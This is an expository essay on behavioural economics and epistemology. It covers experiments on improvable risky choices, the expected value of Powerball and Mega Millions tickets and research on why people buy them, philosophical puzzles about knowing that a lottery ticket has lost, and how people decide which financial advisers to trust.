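Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied two well-known regularities, caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, but not the fourfold pattern.

The tasks measured caution by having people choose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's expected value in half the tasks and $1 below in the other half. Someone who maximised expected value would therefore take the sure amount 50% of the time. In the main experiment, people took it about 75% of the time.

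The common ratio effect is a shift toward the riskier option when experimenters reduce both options' chances of paying out by the same proportion. Suppose a person prefers a certain $23 to an 80% chance of $30. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.2 gives a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, which multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability, the person's preference shouldn't change. But people chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often after the reduction.

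Prospect theory predicts this reversal. Going from certainty to 80% and going from 20% to 16% both cut the probability by a fifth, but the first lowers its weight by 39%, from 1 to 0.61, and the second by only 10%, from 0.26 to 0.23.

The three methods look for different signs of trouble:

- **Characterisation assessment.** People fill in a table showing the chance and payment for each result. An incorrect table means that they misunderstood the options.
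- **Decision confidence.** People rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. Low confidence is supposed to mean that they suspect they chose badly.
- **Pattern matching.** People face similar tasks without risk, in which one option simply pays more. If the same pattern appears there, where it must be an error, researchers infer that it is an error in the lotteries too. This is the reasoning behind Oprea's mirrors.

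| Method | What happened | What it implies about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation assessment | People chose the safe option 75% of the time with correct tables and 67% with incorrect ones | Misunderstanding doesn't explain it |
| Decision confidence | They chose it 78% of the time when fairly confident and 43% when confidence was below 50 | People who take the risk are the ones choosing badly |
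| Pattern matching | They chose the safe option 76% of the time with risk, and its riskless counterpart 64% of the time | Caution is largely an error |

The methods' results conflicted in the same way for the common ratio effect. The effect was larger among people who understood the options and among those who were confident, which suggests that it isn't an error. But it was almost as large in the riskless tasks (14 percentage points) as in the lotteries (17).

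### Why the tests disagree

A mistake in a characterisation table is reliable evidence of a misunderstanding, but people can fill in the table correctly and still choose wrongly. In the riskless tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues knew the right answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table. Some people had worked out both payments and then picked the smaller one. They may not have trusted their arithmetic, since they tended to avoid the option that required a calculation.

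People often lacked confidence in a choice because it was risky, not because they might have chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident and offered eight possible reasons. For half of the lottery choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. Reasons that implied a possible mistake, such as not having understood the options, were top-rated for only 22%. Someone can be sure that taking a gamble was the right decision but unsure that it will pay off, which would explain why people who chose the safe option were more confident.

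Pattern matching failed mainly because people thought the riskless tasks were risky. The tables showed this misunderstanding in 12% of those tasks. When one option was a sure amount, people who misunderstood the task took the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. They seem to have applied their ordinary caution to a risk that wasn't there, so this result doesn't show whether that caution is a mistake when the risk is real.

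Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with the same display for lotteries and riskless tasks and the same kind of training questions. A prominent reminder that a task involved no risk, along with clearer instructions, reduced "safe" choices in the riskless tasks from 60% to 53%. Caution in the lotteries hardly changed, going from 78% to 76%. People still picked the smaller payment in 27% of the riskless tasks, but their errors no longer followed the pattern.

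These results weaken Oprea's defence of the training questions. In the main experiment, people who made errors on the practice questions were more likely to misread riskless tasks later, even though they had received corrections. People who made no errors were slightly more cautious in the lotteries than the rest, so low effort doesn't explain the caution.

Oprea found the opposite, with a stronger pattern in lotteries among people who had made errors. This may be because the two kinds of task differ. Random answers on a price list exaggerate the fourfold pattern, while random choices between two options bring the share of safe choices closer to 50%, which hides people's caution.

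Bernheim and colleagues conclude that pattern matching, as researchers now use it, can't credibly identify improvable choices. This conclusion removes much of the support mirrors gave to the view that probability weighting is a mistake, although the experiments didn't test the fourfold pattern directly. The conclusion also doesn't show that people's choices are good. Each of the three tests can only give a reason to distrust a choice, so a choice that passes them all could still be improvable.

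Other evidence of mistakes doesn't rely on mirrors. Oprea cites 2022 work by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which people endorsed the rules of expected utility theory and then broke them when choosing between lotteries. People who accept a rule and then break it have a reason of their own to reconsider. But other studies Oprea cites found that telling people a lottery's expected value has little effect on how they value it, so the departures aren't due only to an inability to calculate it.

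Someone could therefore give a certainty equivalent of $3.70 for a 10% chance of $25 because they enjoy long odds, gave a rough answer to save effort, or misread the task. Asking people to describe the lottery would identify those who misread the task, but it wouldn't separate those who enjoy long odds from those who took a shortcut, because both groups would correctly say that the chance is 10%.

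## Why people buy state lottery tickets

State lotteries have far longer odds than laboratory ones, and people play them with their own money. In 2024, Americans spent nearly $105 billion on tickets and got about $70 billion back in prizes, according to Census Bureau figures cited in the National Taxpayers Union's *Why Do States Continue to Run Lotteries?* As a group, buyers lost about a third of what they spent. They may be misjudging their chances or paying for something they enjoy.

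### What a ticket is worth

For the Powerball drawing of 4 November 2026, a ticket cost $2 and the advertised jackpot was $835 million. The chance of winning it was 1 in 292,201,338. Multiplying the jackpot by that chance gives $2.86, which makes the ticket look like a bargain.

But the advertised figure is the total of 30 payments spread over 29 years. JC Post's *Powerball drawing for 10th largest prize in game history* (2026) gives the cash value as $357.9 million. Winners may also have to share the jackpot and pay tax on it. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues' *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (2023) estimates that sharing reduces the expected jackpot to 91% of its full value on average, and deducts 30% from all prizes for income tax.

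| | Expected value per ticket |
|---|---|
| Advertised jackpot | $2.86 |
| Jackpot in cash | $1.22 |
| Jackpot in cash, after sharing | $1.11 |
| Jackpot in cash, after sharing and tax | $0.78 |
| Smaller prizes, after tax | $0.22 |
| **Jackpot and smaller prizes, after sharing and tax** | **$1.00** |

So even with one of the largest jackpots in the game's history, the ticket was worth about half its price.

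On the same assumptions, a ticket would be worth $2 if the advertised jackpot reached about $1.9 billion. But larger jackpots attract more buyers, which makes sharing more likely. If the other players hold N tickets with random numbers, and each ticket has a chance p of winning, a winner keeps on average a fraction (1 − e^(−Np)) / (Np) of the jackpot. Players bought 652 million tickets for the busiest drawing of the 2010s. If they bought that many Powerball tickets, a winner would keep 40% on average, and the jackpot would have to reach about $4.3 billion for a ticket to be worth $2.

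Mega Millions, the other big national game, changed its rules in April 2025. According to the Oklahoma Lottery, the price rose from $2 to $5 and the jackpot odds improved slightly, from 1 in 302.6 million to 1 in 290.5 million. Every ticket now also has a multiplier of 2 to 10 for the smaller prizes. The advertised jackpot for 4 December 2026 was $734 million (Broderick, 2026, *Mega Millions jackpot climbs to $734 million ahead of Friday drawing*). A $5 ticket for that drawing was worth about $1.50, assuming that the jackpot's cash value was the same share of the advertised figure as Powerball's and that the average multiplier is 3.

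### Rollovers and price changes as experiments

When nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next drawing. One Powerball jackpot grew to $835 million through 35 drawings without a winner before a ticket from New Jersey won it (Boggs, 2026, *After 35 drawings, someone finally wins the Powerball jackpot*).

Sales rise with the jackpot, but lotteries also advertise a larger jackpot when they expect higher sales, so simply comparing sales at different jackpots would mix up cause and effect. Lockwood and colleagues used the randomness of the draw to avoid this problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody will win tonight, in which case the next jackpot might be $110 million. If somebody does win, it might fall back to $24 million. Which happens doesn't depend on how much people want tickets, so the difference in sales shows the effect of the jackpot.

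They applied this method to 2,035 Powerball and Mega Millions drawings between 2010 and 2020. To measure the effect of price, they used the ticket price increases from $1 to $2 by Powerball in 2012 and Mega Millions in 2017. California law makes the second prize roll over too, so they could measure its effect there in the same way as the jackpot's.

| Change | Effect on ticket sales |
|---|---|
| Jackpot's expected value rises by 10 cents | +19% |
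| Ticket price falls by 10 cents | +5% |
| Second prize's expected value rises by 10 cents | +1%, indistinguishable from zero |

In proportional terms, buyers respond more than three times as strongly to a dollar added to the jackpot's expected value as to a dollar off the ticket price. A risk-averse person would respond more to the price cut, because it is a certain saving, while a larger jackpot only gives more money to a winner who would be rich anyway. The estimate for price is weaker because it comes from only two price changes, and both games changed their prizes at the same time.

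Many buyers probably had no idea how large the second prize was, which may explain why they didn't respond to it. Lotteries put the jackpot on billboards, but Californians who wanted to know the next second prize had to look up the last one and estimate how much it had grown.

Two other rule changes made jackpots harder to win without changing the ticket price. Mega Millions lengthened its jackpot odds from 1 in 176 million to 1 in 259 million in 2013, and Powerball went from 1 in 175 million to 1 in 292 million in 2015. Lockwood and colleagues found no detectable effect on sales after allowing for the size of the jackpot. Buyers seem to respond to the amount they could win and hardly at all to their chance of winning it.

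Joshua Johnston, who heads the Mega Millions game, told the Associated Press before the 2025 change that "people really want big jackpots." He expected sales to rise despite the $5 price.

### Where the figure of 221 comes from

Lockwood and colleagues estimate that people choose as if the chance of winning the jackpot were 221 times as large as it is. This figure is so large partly because they assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person. They assume that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar is worth only about 1.5 cents to the winner of an average jackpot. Sales respond 3.4 times as strongly to a dollar of expected jackpot winnings as to a dollar of ticket price. To respond that strongly, a buyer must give the jackpot about 3.4 / 0.015 times its true probability, which is more than 200.

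If an extra dollar were worth as much to a winner as to anyone else, the weight would be only 3.4 times the probability. Lockwood and colleagues reject assumptions that go far in this direction because those assumptions imply that nobody would buy a ticket when the jackpot is at its minimum. This argument is reasonable within their model, but the figure of 221 still depends as much on the assumed value of money to the rich as on how people treat the odds.

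The model's formula for the weight is

weight = 0.000000755 + 0.35 × probability

Applying it to Powerball's prizes gives these results:

| Prize | True chance | People choose as if it were | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 1 in 292 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 221 |
| $1 million | 1 in 11.7 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 9 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 913,000 | 1 in 880,000 | 1.04 |
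| $100 (four white balls) | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 97,000 | 0.4 |

Only the jackpot and the second prize varied enough to measure how buyers responded, so the last two rows come from the shape of the formula. Prospect theory's usual weighting function doesn't fit the sales data, because it would multiply the chance of winning the jackpot by about 2,000 and the second prize by about 500, and buyers would then respond strongly to both.

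As with laboratory lotteries, buyers may know the true odds and still give the jackpot extra weight, here because they enjoy imagining the win. Lockwood and colleagues estimate from a survey that bias accounts for about 30% of the extra weight, and they attribute the rest to motives such as this enjoyment.

### Who buys tickets, and what they know

The survey covered 2,879 American adults in April 2020, from a panel that recruits households at random. More than 40% had spent nothing on lotteries in 2019, while the top 10% of spenders accounted for 56% of the spending. Respondents reported spending an average of $15 a month, which would add up to $47 billion a year nationally. Actual sales were $87 billion, so people evidently under-reported their spending.

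People in households with incomes under $50,000 spent an average of $17 a month on lottery tickets, compared with $13 for those in households with incomes over $100,000. At these rates, a household with one buyer spends about 0.5% of its income on tickets if it earns $40,000 a year, and about 0.1% if it earns $150,000.

Poorer respondents also did worse on questions about money and numbers. Those with household incomes under $20,000 got 44% of these questions wrong, compared with 17% for those above $100,000. People who got more wrong spent more on lotteries, even when Lockwood and colleagues compared people with similar incomes and education who enjoyed playing about equally.

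People generally underestimated how much lotteries return to players. On average, they guessed that 29% of ticket money goes back as prizes, when the true figure was 60%. Their error may be smaller than it looks, since they could have been thinking of Powerball and Mega Millions, whose prizes were worth only about 30% of the ticket price before tax. The overall figure was higher because scratch cards, which return more to players, made up most sales.

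Most people were not overconfident about their own luck either, since 65% expected to win back as much as the average player.

### Would unbiased people spend 43% less?

Lockwood and colleagues used the survey to predict that Americans would spend 43% less on lottery tickets if they had perfect self-control, matched the best scores on money and statistics, and held correct beliefs about lottery returns. Their published 2025 version gives the same figure and the same pattern of responses to the jackpot, price and second prize. The 221, the 30% and the survey's 29% come from the 2023 draft.

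To get the 43%, they estimated how spending differs between people with more and less of each bias. They then calculated what each person would spend with none. Suppose someone spends $20 a month, scores one standard deviation below the best on financial questions and two below the best on statistical ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) The estimated effects are 0.123 and 0.101 per standard deviation, on the logarithm of spending plus $1. Removing both biases gives

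$21 / e^(0.123 + 2 × 0.101) − $1 = $14.17

Adding up such predictions for everyone, with all the biases included, gives the 43%.

This calculation would show the effect of removing bias only if people with different scores were otherwise alike, and Lockwood and colleagues warn that they may not be. When the researchers accounted for people's enjoyment of playing and attitudes to risk, the estimated effects of the biases shrank considerably, and unmeasured differences could shrink them further. In the abstract of their 2021 working paper, they wrote more cautiously that measures of bias "statistically account for" 43% of purchases.

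The measure of self-control is a particular problem because it is based on whether people say they play the lottery too little, too much or the right amount. People who spend a lot have more reason to say "too much", so the spending could cause the answer. This measure has the largest estimated effect of any of the biases.

The 43% does not measure how badly people judge probabilities. Lockwood and colleagues repeated the survey a year later to correct for unreliable answers. With this correction, the effect of self-control more than doubled, while the effect of statistical mistakes fell almost to zero. The effect of financial illiteracy rose, but was only weakly significant. People who are financially illiterate also tend to make statistical mistakes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even so, the corrected results give little support to the idea that people buy tickets mainly because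 they misunderstand chance.

### Enjoyment, escape or error

People's answers about enjoyment predicted their spending better than any measure of bias. A one-standard-deviation difference in how fun people found the lottery was associated with a difference of 0.61 in the logarithm of spending, about twice the figure for self-control. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Lockwood said most buyers expressed no regret, unlike people asked about smoking, drinking or gambling.

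If people buy lottery tickets partly to daydream about winning, someone who buys a $2 Powerball ticket gets prizes worth $1 on average and pays the other dollar for a few days of daydreaming, which may be a fair price. This account also explains why buyers ignore the odds, since they need only some chance of winning to daydream about it. But one ticket is enough for that, so daydreaming doesn't explain why anyone buys ten tickets for the same drawing. People who buy many tickets may also call the lottery fun to justify what they spend.

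Kearney (2004), in *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior*, found that households cut their non-gambling spending by about $46 a month when their state introduced a lottery. The lottery did not simply replace other kinds of gambling.

Another explanation is that poor people buy tickets because they see no other way to become rich. *Entertainment, Poverty, and the Demand for State Lotteries*, by the economists Blalock, Just and Simon, compares this with the idea that poor people buy them as cheap entertainment. They found that states sold more lottery tickets when poverty was higher, but that cinema ticket sales did not rise with poverty in the same way. This suggests that lotteries offer poor people something that other cheap entertainment doesn't.

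Lockwood and colleagues' survey provides some evidence against the idea that poverty itself drives people to buy tickets. If it did, people should buy fewer when their incomes rise. But people whose incomes had risen over the previous year had, if anything, increased their spending on lotteries. Respondents also predicted that they would cut this spending by an average of only 1.4% if their income doubled. Neither result is conclusive, because other things change along with income and people may not know how they would react.

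*Reference dependence and lottery participation* (Zubrickas, 2026) offers a version of the escape theory based on how far people are below the income they want. Someone earning $100,000 who hopes for $300,000 may buy tickets, while someone content with $30,000 doesn't. Below the target income, each extra dollar can be worth more than the last, so a small chance of reaching the target can be worth more than the ticket costs. Playing can therefore be rational even for someone who knows the exact odds.

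Zubrickas also uses the model to explain why buyers ignore the second prize. A million dollars leaves many people short of their target for lifetime income, while the jackpot takes them past it. In the model, a larger second prize makes winning more attractive but also makes the money already spent on tickets matter more to the winner, and these two effects can cancel out.

But with the paper's own parameters, they cancel only if the person spends at least $760,000 on tickets. For someone who spends a few dollars, the second prize should matter more than half as much as the jackpot. The model gives a coherent reason to play, but inattention better explains why buyers don't respond to the second prize.

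Zubrickas suggests testing the theory in experiments without small probabilities. Players and non-players should still choose differently in them if unmet targets drive lottery play, but not if the weighting of small probabilities does.

### What people's choice of numbers reveals

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an independent event becomes less likely because it has just happened, such as another head after three heads in a row. In Lockwood and colleagues' survey, 29% of answers about the next toss of a fair coin were not 50%, though some of these could reflect the opposite error of thinking a repeat more likely.

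Lottery records show the gambler's fallacy. In 1993 the economists Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook studied Maryland's daily numbers game, in which players bet on a three-digit number. The amount bet on a number fell sharply after it won and took several months to recover. Maryland paid winners a fixed amount, so avoiding recent winners did not lower players' expected winnings.

In New Jersey, where winners shared a pool of money, avoiding numbers that had won recently cost players money. The economist Dek Terrell reported in 1994 that a winning number paid an average of $349 if it had won within the previous week, compared with $260 if it hadn't won for at least eight weeks. Fewer people had bet on the recent winners, so each winning ticket got a larger share.

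Players also make the opposite mistake of expecting past luck to continue. A 2016 study of Danish lotto players by Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran found that they avoided numbers from the previous week's draw but favoured numbers that had come up often in recent weeks. In 2008 Jonathan Guryan and Melissa Kearney found that Texas shops sold 12% to 38% more tickets for a game in the week after selling a ticket that won a large prize in it.

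People's choice of numbers is better evidence of mistaken beliefs than their decision to play. Every number costs the same and lets players dream about the jackpot equally well, so enjoyment doesn't easily explain why thousands of people stop playing a number just after it wins. But someone who avoids last week's numbers may still know the overall odds of winning.

### What a purchase reveals

Someone who buys a lottery ticket thinks it is worth at least its price, counting both the prizes and any enjoyment. The purchase is very weak evidence of how likely the buyer thought they were to win. The table uses the November Powerball ticket and assumes that twice as much money is worth twice as much to each buyer.

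| Buyer's estimate of the jackpot odds | Value of the prizes to the buyer | Enjoyment needed to justify paying $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 million | $2.00 | None |
| 1 in 292 million (correct) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.45 | $1.55 |

Three people can buy the same lottery ticket even if one overestimates the chance of winning, one estimates it correctly and one greatly underestimates it. The sale alone doesn't show which buyer is which, or whether any of them could have chosen better. To find out what buyers believe, researchers have to ask them or study choices between options with much the same price and possible enjoyment, such as which number to pick.

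Not buying a ticket is no better evidence of how someone judges probabilities than buying one, since a person who greatly overestimates the chance of winning may still dislike risk or find lotteries dull.

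## Why people accept a report but not long odds

A Powerball ticket has a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot. Most people would say that the buyer doesn't know the ticket has lost until the result comes out. If the buyer reads in a newspaper that other numbers won, they would say that the buyer does know, even though newspapers surely misprint lottery results more often than once in 292 million.

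### What people say about losing tickets

Philosophers had long taken these reactions for granted. Turri and Friedman (2013) tested them in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*. They gave each of 143 people one of three stories about Ellen, whose lottery ticket had lost. In one story, Ellen missed the news but recalled that a ticket had a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. In another, she saw different numbers announced on the evening news. In the third, she saw the news and recalled that newscasters misreport the winning number 1 time in 10 million. People then chose whether Ellen "knows" or "only believes" that her ticket lost.

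| What Ellen relied on | Said she knows | Saw some chance that the ticket had won |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | 20% | 88% |
| The news, with a stated chance of error | 66% | 90% |
| The news | 80% | 39% |

Longer odds make little difference to whether people say that someone knows a ticket has lost. In *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018), 14% of people said that the owner of a losing raffle ticket knew it had lost when the chance of winning was 1 in 10,000, and 17% said so when the chance was 1 in 10^80 (a 1 followed by 80 zeros). But the share who called the owner's belief justified rose from 82% to 97%.

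Comparing the chance of a misprint with the chance of a jackpot also understates how much the newspaper adds. Suppose it misprints one result in 10,000. A reader who concludes that the Powerball ticket lost is wrong only if the ticket won and the newspaper misprinted the number, which has a chance of about 1 in 2.9 trillion. The reader therefore has much better evidence than someone who knows only the odds. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most people didn't count a belief as knowledge even when its chance of error was 1 in 10^80.

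### Kyburg's lottery paradox

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg published a related puzzle about rational belief. Imagine a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner.

1. It is rational to accept any claim that is probable enough, say at least 99%.
2. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it is rational to accept, of each one, that it will lose.
3. If it is rational to accept each of several claims, it is rational to accept them all together. So it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose.
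4. It is also rational to accept that one ticket will win, because the rules guarantee it.
5. It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

These statements can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem returns in a larger lottery. Kyburg himself answered that a person can rationally accept each claim without accepting all of them together. Others deny that a high probability is enough for acceptance.

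The probabilities in the paradox are coherent, since someone who gives each ticket a 0.1% chance of winning has probabilities that add up to 100%. The contradiction appears only when the person goes from thinking each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing to simply believing that it will lose. Most people seem willing to do this. In one of Ebert and colleagues' surveys, 83% of those who saw only the odds said that believing the ticket had lost was justified.

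### Possible explanations

The philosopher John Hawthorne uses similar reasoning to explain why people won't call this knowledge. In a passage quoted in Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* (2016), he describes a person who pictures all the tickets that could win and sees that the reason for dismissing one applies equally to the rest. If Ellen could know that her ticket lost, she could know the same about every ticket, which is absurd.

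Turri objects that there is no evidence that people go through these steps. People also hesitate when nothing guarantees a "winner". Friedman and Turri's *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?* describes a woman who sees a dancing bear and wonders whether it is a person in a costume. When she looked again carefully, 74% of participants said she knew the bear was real, compared with 42% when she considered the odds. Still, 42% is much higher than the usual figure for lottery tickets, so the guaranteed winner may explain part of the reluctance about lottery tickets.

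Stewart Cohen suggested in 1988 that statistical reasons make people reluctant to speak of knowledge because they draw attention to the chance of error. But mentioning a newscaster's error rate also draws attention to that chance, and 66% still said that Ellen knew her ticket had lost. Among people who agreed that there was some chance it had won, 63% said she knew in each of the news stories, compared with 14% when she had only the odds.

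Gilbert Harman and Dana Nelkin attribute the difference between a report and long odds to a causal or explanatory link between the belief and the fact. The draw leads the newscaster to announce certain numbers, and the announcement leads Ellen to believe that she lost. If her ticket had won, she would probably have heard so, but someone relying on the odds would still have believed that it lost.

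Turri and Friedman tested this explanation with a story in which the mafia had rigged the lottery, leaving everyone else a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. Only 14% said that Ellen knew she had lost, compared with 27% when she relied on ordinary odds and 89% when she relied on a news report. In later studies, the rigging made people more willing to say that she knew. When Friedman and Turri gave everyone the same mafia story, 35% said that Ellen knew if she relied on the rigging, and 14% if she relied on the resulting odds.

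These results count against the idea that any causal information is enough, but they are a poor test of Harman's idea. The rigging explains why outsiders usually lose, but it doesn't connect Ellen's belief to the result of the draw. If she had won despite the rigging, she would still have believed that she had lost.

Martin Smith, who worked on the survey with Ebert and Durbach, argues that a newspaper printing the wrong numbers must have an explanation, such as a typing error, whereas a ticket can win a fair lottery without anything having gone wrong, however unlikely the win. He concludes that the newspaper report justifies believing that the ticket lost, while the odds justify only believing that it very probably lost.

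Most people think the odds do justify believing that the ticket has lost. They might have been confusing "lost" with "very probably lost", so Ebert and colleagues asked some of them about "very probably lost" first. This made almost no difference, with 82% of that group saying the odds justified believing the ticket had lost, compared with 84% of the others. Smith's theory could still be right about what justifies a belief, but it doesn't describe how most people use the word "justified".

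Turri and Friedman suspect that habit also plays a part, since "Hey, you never know" was an advertising slogan of the New York lottery. They told 242 people about a banknote whose serial number was 99.999999% certain not to match another number. When the other number was Barack Obama's phone number, 63% said that the character in the story knew the numbers were different. When it was the winning lottery number, 50% said so. The effect is modest, and even the lottery figure is well above the usual 20%.

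### Evidence about one case or about a group

Friedman and Turri found more generally that people are less willing to say someone knows something about an individual when they have inferred it from facts about a group. In one story, a landowner's device gives a 1 in 10 million chance that soil has a certain property. When the device had tested the landowner's own soil, 48% of participants said he knew his soil lacked the property, compared with 27% when the figure was for soil in the area.

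In three further stories, the evidence made a conclusion 99% likely. Evidence about the particular object raised the share of people who spoke of knowledge from 49% to 68% for a plant and from 42% to 61% for a beret. It made no significant difference for an ancient bowl.

Turri applied the same idea to lottery tickets in an experiment with 209 people. Some read that research showed 99% of all tickets lose. Others read that a statistical analysis of the ticket owner's numbers showed they were 99% likely to lose. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the owner knew the ticket was a loser. The average was 3.24 among those given the general figure and 4.62 among those given the figure for the owner's numbers. Both groups put the chance that the ticket was a loser at 98% on average.

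In a fair lottery, every set of numbers has the same chance, so analysing the owner's numbers doesn't help predict whether the ticket will win. People still gave extra weight to evidence that only sounded specific to the ticket.

### The bus cases

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells found a similar difference in verdicts. Mock jurors read about a colour-blind woman, Mrs Prob, who saw a bus hit and kill her dog. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. In a civil case like this, jurors should find a company liable if it is more likely than not responsible.

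In one version, Blue Bus ran 80% of the buses. In another, an attendant at a nearby weigh station had written "blue bus" in a log shortly before the accident, and such entries were right 80% of the time. Turri reports that in both versions people thought it 80% likely that a blue bus was responsible, but they tended to find the company liable only in the version with the attendant.

Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, gives the wording of another of Wells's versions, in which an investigator compares tyre tracks from the scene with ten buses from each company, and they match eight blue buses and two grey ones. Jurors are reluctant to find Blue Bus liable on this evidence too. A causal explanation does not easily account for their reluctance, because the bus that hit the dog made the tracks. The evidence is also exactly as strong as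 the attendant's entry, since both have a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% to 20%).

In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) investigated why people accept a report but not long odds. According to Tripp, they found that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so the effect isn't simply due to trust in people. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent, as they can when two grey buses have matching tyres. But direct measures of what jurors imagined explained only part of the difference in verdicts.

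A later study that Turri describes used the same source for both kinds of evidence. Participants read that a computer analysis of video footage showed either that 80% of the taxis on the road were blue, or that the taxi that destroyed a man's rose garden was 80% likely to be blue. Both groups put the probability that a blue taxi was responsible at about 80%, but those who read about the taxis on the road were less willing to rule against the blue taxi company.

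Stronger statistics can change verdicts, although they hardly affect whether people say they know something. Ebert and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Wright and others in which mock jurors were unwilling to find a defendant liable on statistics alone at 80%, but most did at 99.9%.

### When preferring a report is a mistake

Lottery ticket holders have a practical reason to treat a report differently from long odds. Before the buyer learns the result, the jackpot part of the November Powerball ticket is worth about 78 cents, after allowing for tax and sharing the prize. Once a newspaper that misprints one result in 10,000 has reported other numbers, it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The buyer should therefore check the result before throwing the ticket away, but doesn't need to check again after reading the report.

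If people say "she knows" partly to mean "she can stop checking", they are right to wait for the report before saying it. Peter Baumann's *DeRose On Lotteries* (2020) distinguishes knowing something from ending an inquiry into it, and defends the minority view that people can know a ticket will lose. But the need to check can't explain every answer. When a ticket had a 1 in 10^80 chance of winning $100,000, looking up the result wasn't worth the effort, yet most people still denied that the owner knew it was a losing ticket.

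Trusting a report over the odds is clearly a mistake when it leads people to neglect base rates. In a well-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The correct probability that it was blue is 41%, but people typically answer 80%.

In the bus cases, people gave the right probability, so any mistake must be in the verdict. Suppose blue buses cause 80 of 100 such accidents. Courts would get 20 cases wrong if they always held Blue Bus liable, and 80 wrong if they never did. Relying on an attendant who is right 80% of the time would also produce 20 errors. A law review article, *Statistical Evidence* (2022), adds that standards other than accuracy for good belief don't neatly show that statistical evidence isn't enough for legal responsibility.

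In a 2012 paper, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher defend the courts' reluctance to rule on odds alone by looking at incentives instead of accuracy. Suppose a rodeo charges $20 for a ticket and most of the crowd climbs the fence. If a court makes every spectator pay $50 because most of them cheated, honest spectators lose $70 and cheats lose $50, so cheating still saves $20, as it would if nobody were sued. But if the court relies on a witness who is right about each person 80% of the time, an honest spectator expects to lose $30 and a cheat $40, so buying a ticket is cheaper.

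This is a good reason to look for evidence about individuals, but not always a reason to ignore statistics when there is no other evidence. If traffic figures decide the bus cases, Blue Bus pays whenever nobody can identify the bus, so it has a reason to prevent accidents and Grey Bus does not. If courts reject the figures, neither company has that reason.

The incentive argument also doesn't justify ignoring base rates in private judgements. A court's rule can change whether people buy rodeo tickets, but a patient's chance of having a disease is the same whether or not they consider how rare it is.

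## How people decide which advisers to trust

The mock jurors in the bus cases knew that the attendant was right 80% of the time. Clients and patients seldom know how often their advisers are right. They usually can't check the advice either, since anyone able to check it would need an adviser less. They have to rely on cues such as qualifications, a confident manner or apparent goodwill.

These cues can mislead people badly. *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2012 study for which Australia's financial regulator recruited consumers to report on meetings with financial advisers. Over 80% of them said they trusted the adviser, but only 5% had received advice that the regulator rated as good.

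A cue such as a certificate is evidence about the adviser, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Suppose half of all advisers are good, and 80% of the good ones hold the certificate, compared with 40% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an adviser with the certificate has a 67% chance of being good. In another market, where bad advisers are as likely to hold it as good ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the certificate doesn't help people identify good advisers.

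### Credentials and confidence

Agnew and colleagues showed Australians 11 financial credentials, some real and some invented, and asked which ones suggested good or bad advice. People rated Certified Financial Planner highest, which is the most respected credential in Australia. But their next two choices, "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation", were invented.

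In the main experiment, 1,274 Australians watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other gave incorrect advice, and people could win money by choosing correctly. Some advisers had the words "Certified Financial Planner" next to their name. The label was unrelated to the quality of the advice, but on the first topic it made people about five percentage points more likely to choose an adviser's recommendation.

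Outside the laboratory, a credential can be informative if the body that awards it tests people properly. But even real expertise may help less than clients expect. *Devin G. Pope Says Expert Advice Isn’t Always Better* describes a study in which Pope asked 208 academic experts on decision-making, and several hundred students and other non-experts, to predict which incentives would get people to press two keys fastest. Pope concludes that expertise matters but has limited predictive power.

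People also treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reviews research showing that people do this even though confidence and accuracy are weakly related at best, and even when advisers exaggerate their confidence to win clients.

An adviser's confidence can be misleading. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, asked 600 adults in England and Wales ten economic questions and recorded how sure they were of each answer. Of the participants, 46% were more confident, on average, in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On the hardest question, 401 people were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, while 137 people got it right. Someone who picked an adviser at random from the participants who were that sure would have had at least a 74% chance of hearing a wrong answer.

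Advisers' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy when they regularly find out whether they were right. For example, a stated probability of 90% was more reliable from the Chicago weather forecasters than from the doctors.

### Agreement with one's own view

People may think an adviser who shares their opinions is more likely to be right. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can tell when agreement is a bad sign. They gave 272 students at York and Southampton 11 multiple-choice questions on economics. After answering each question, the students saw the answers of two computerised advisers, without knowing which was the expert and which was the charlatan.

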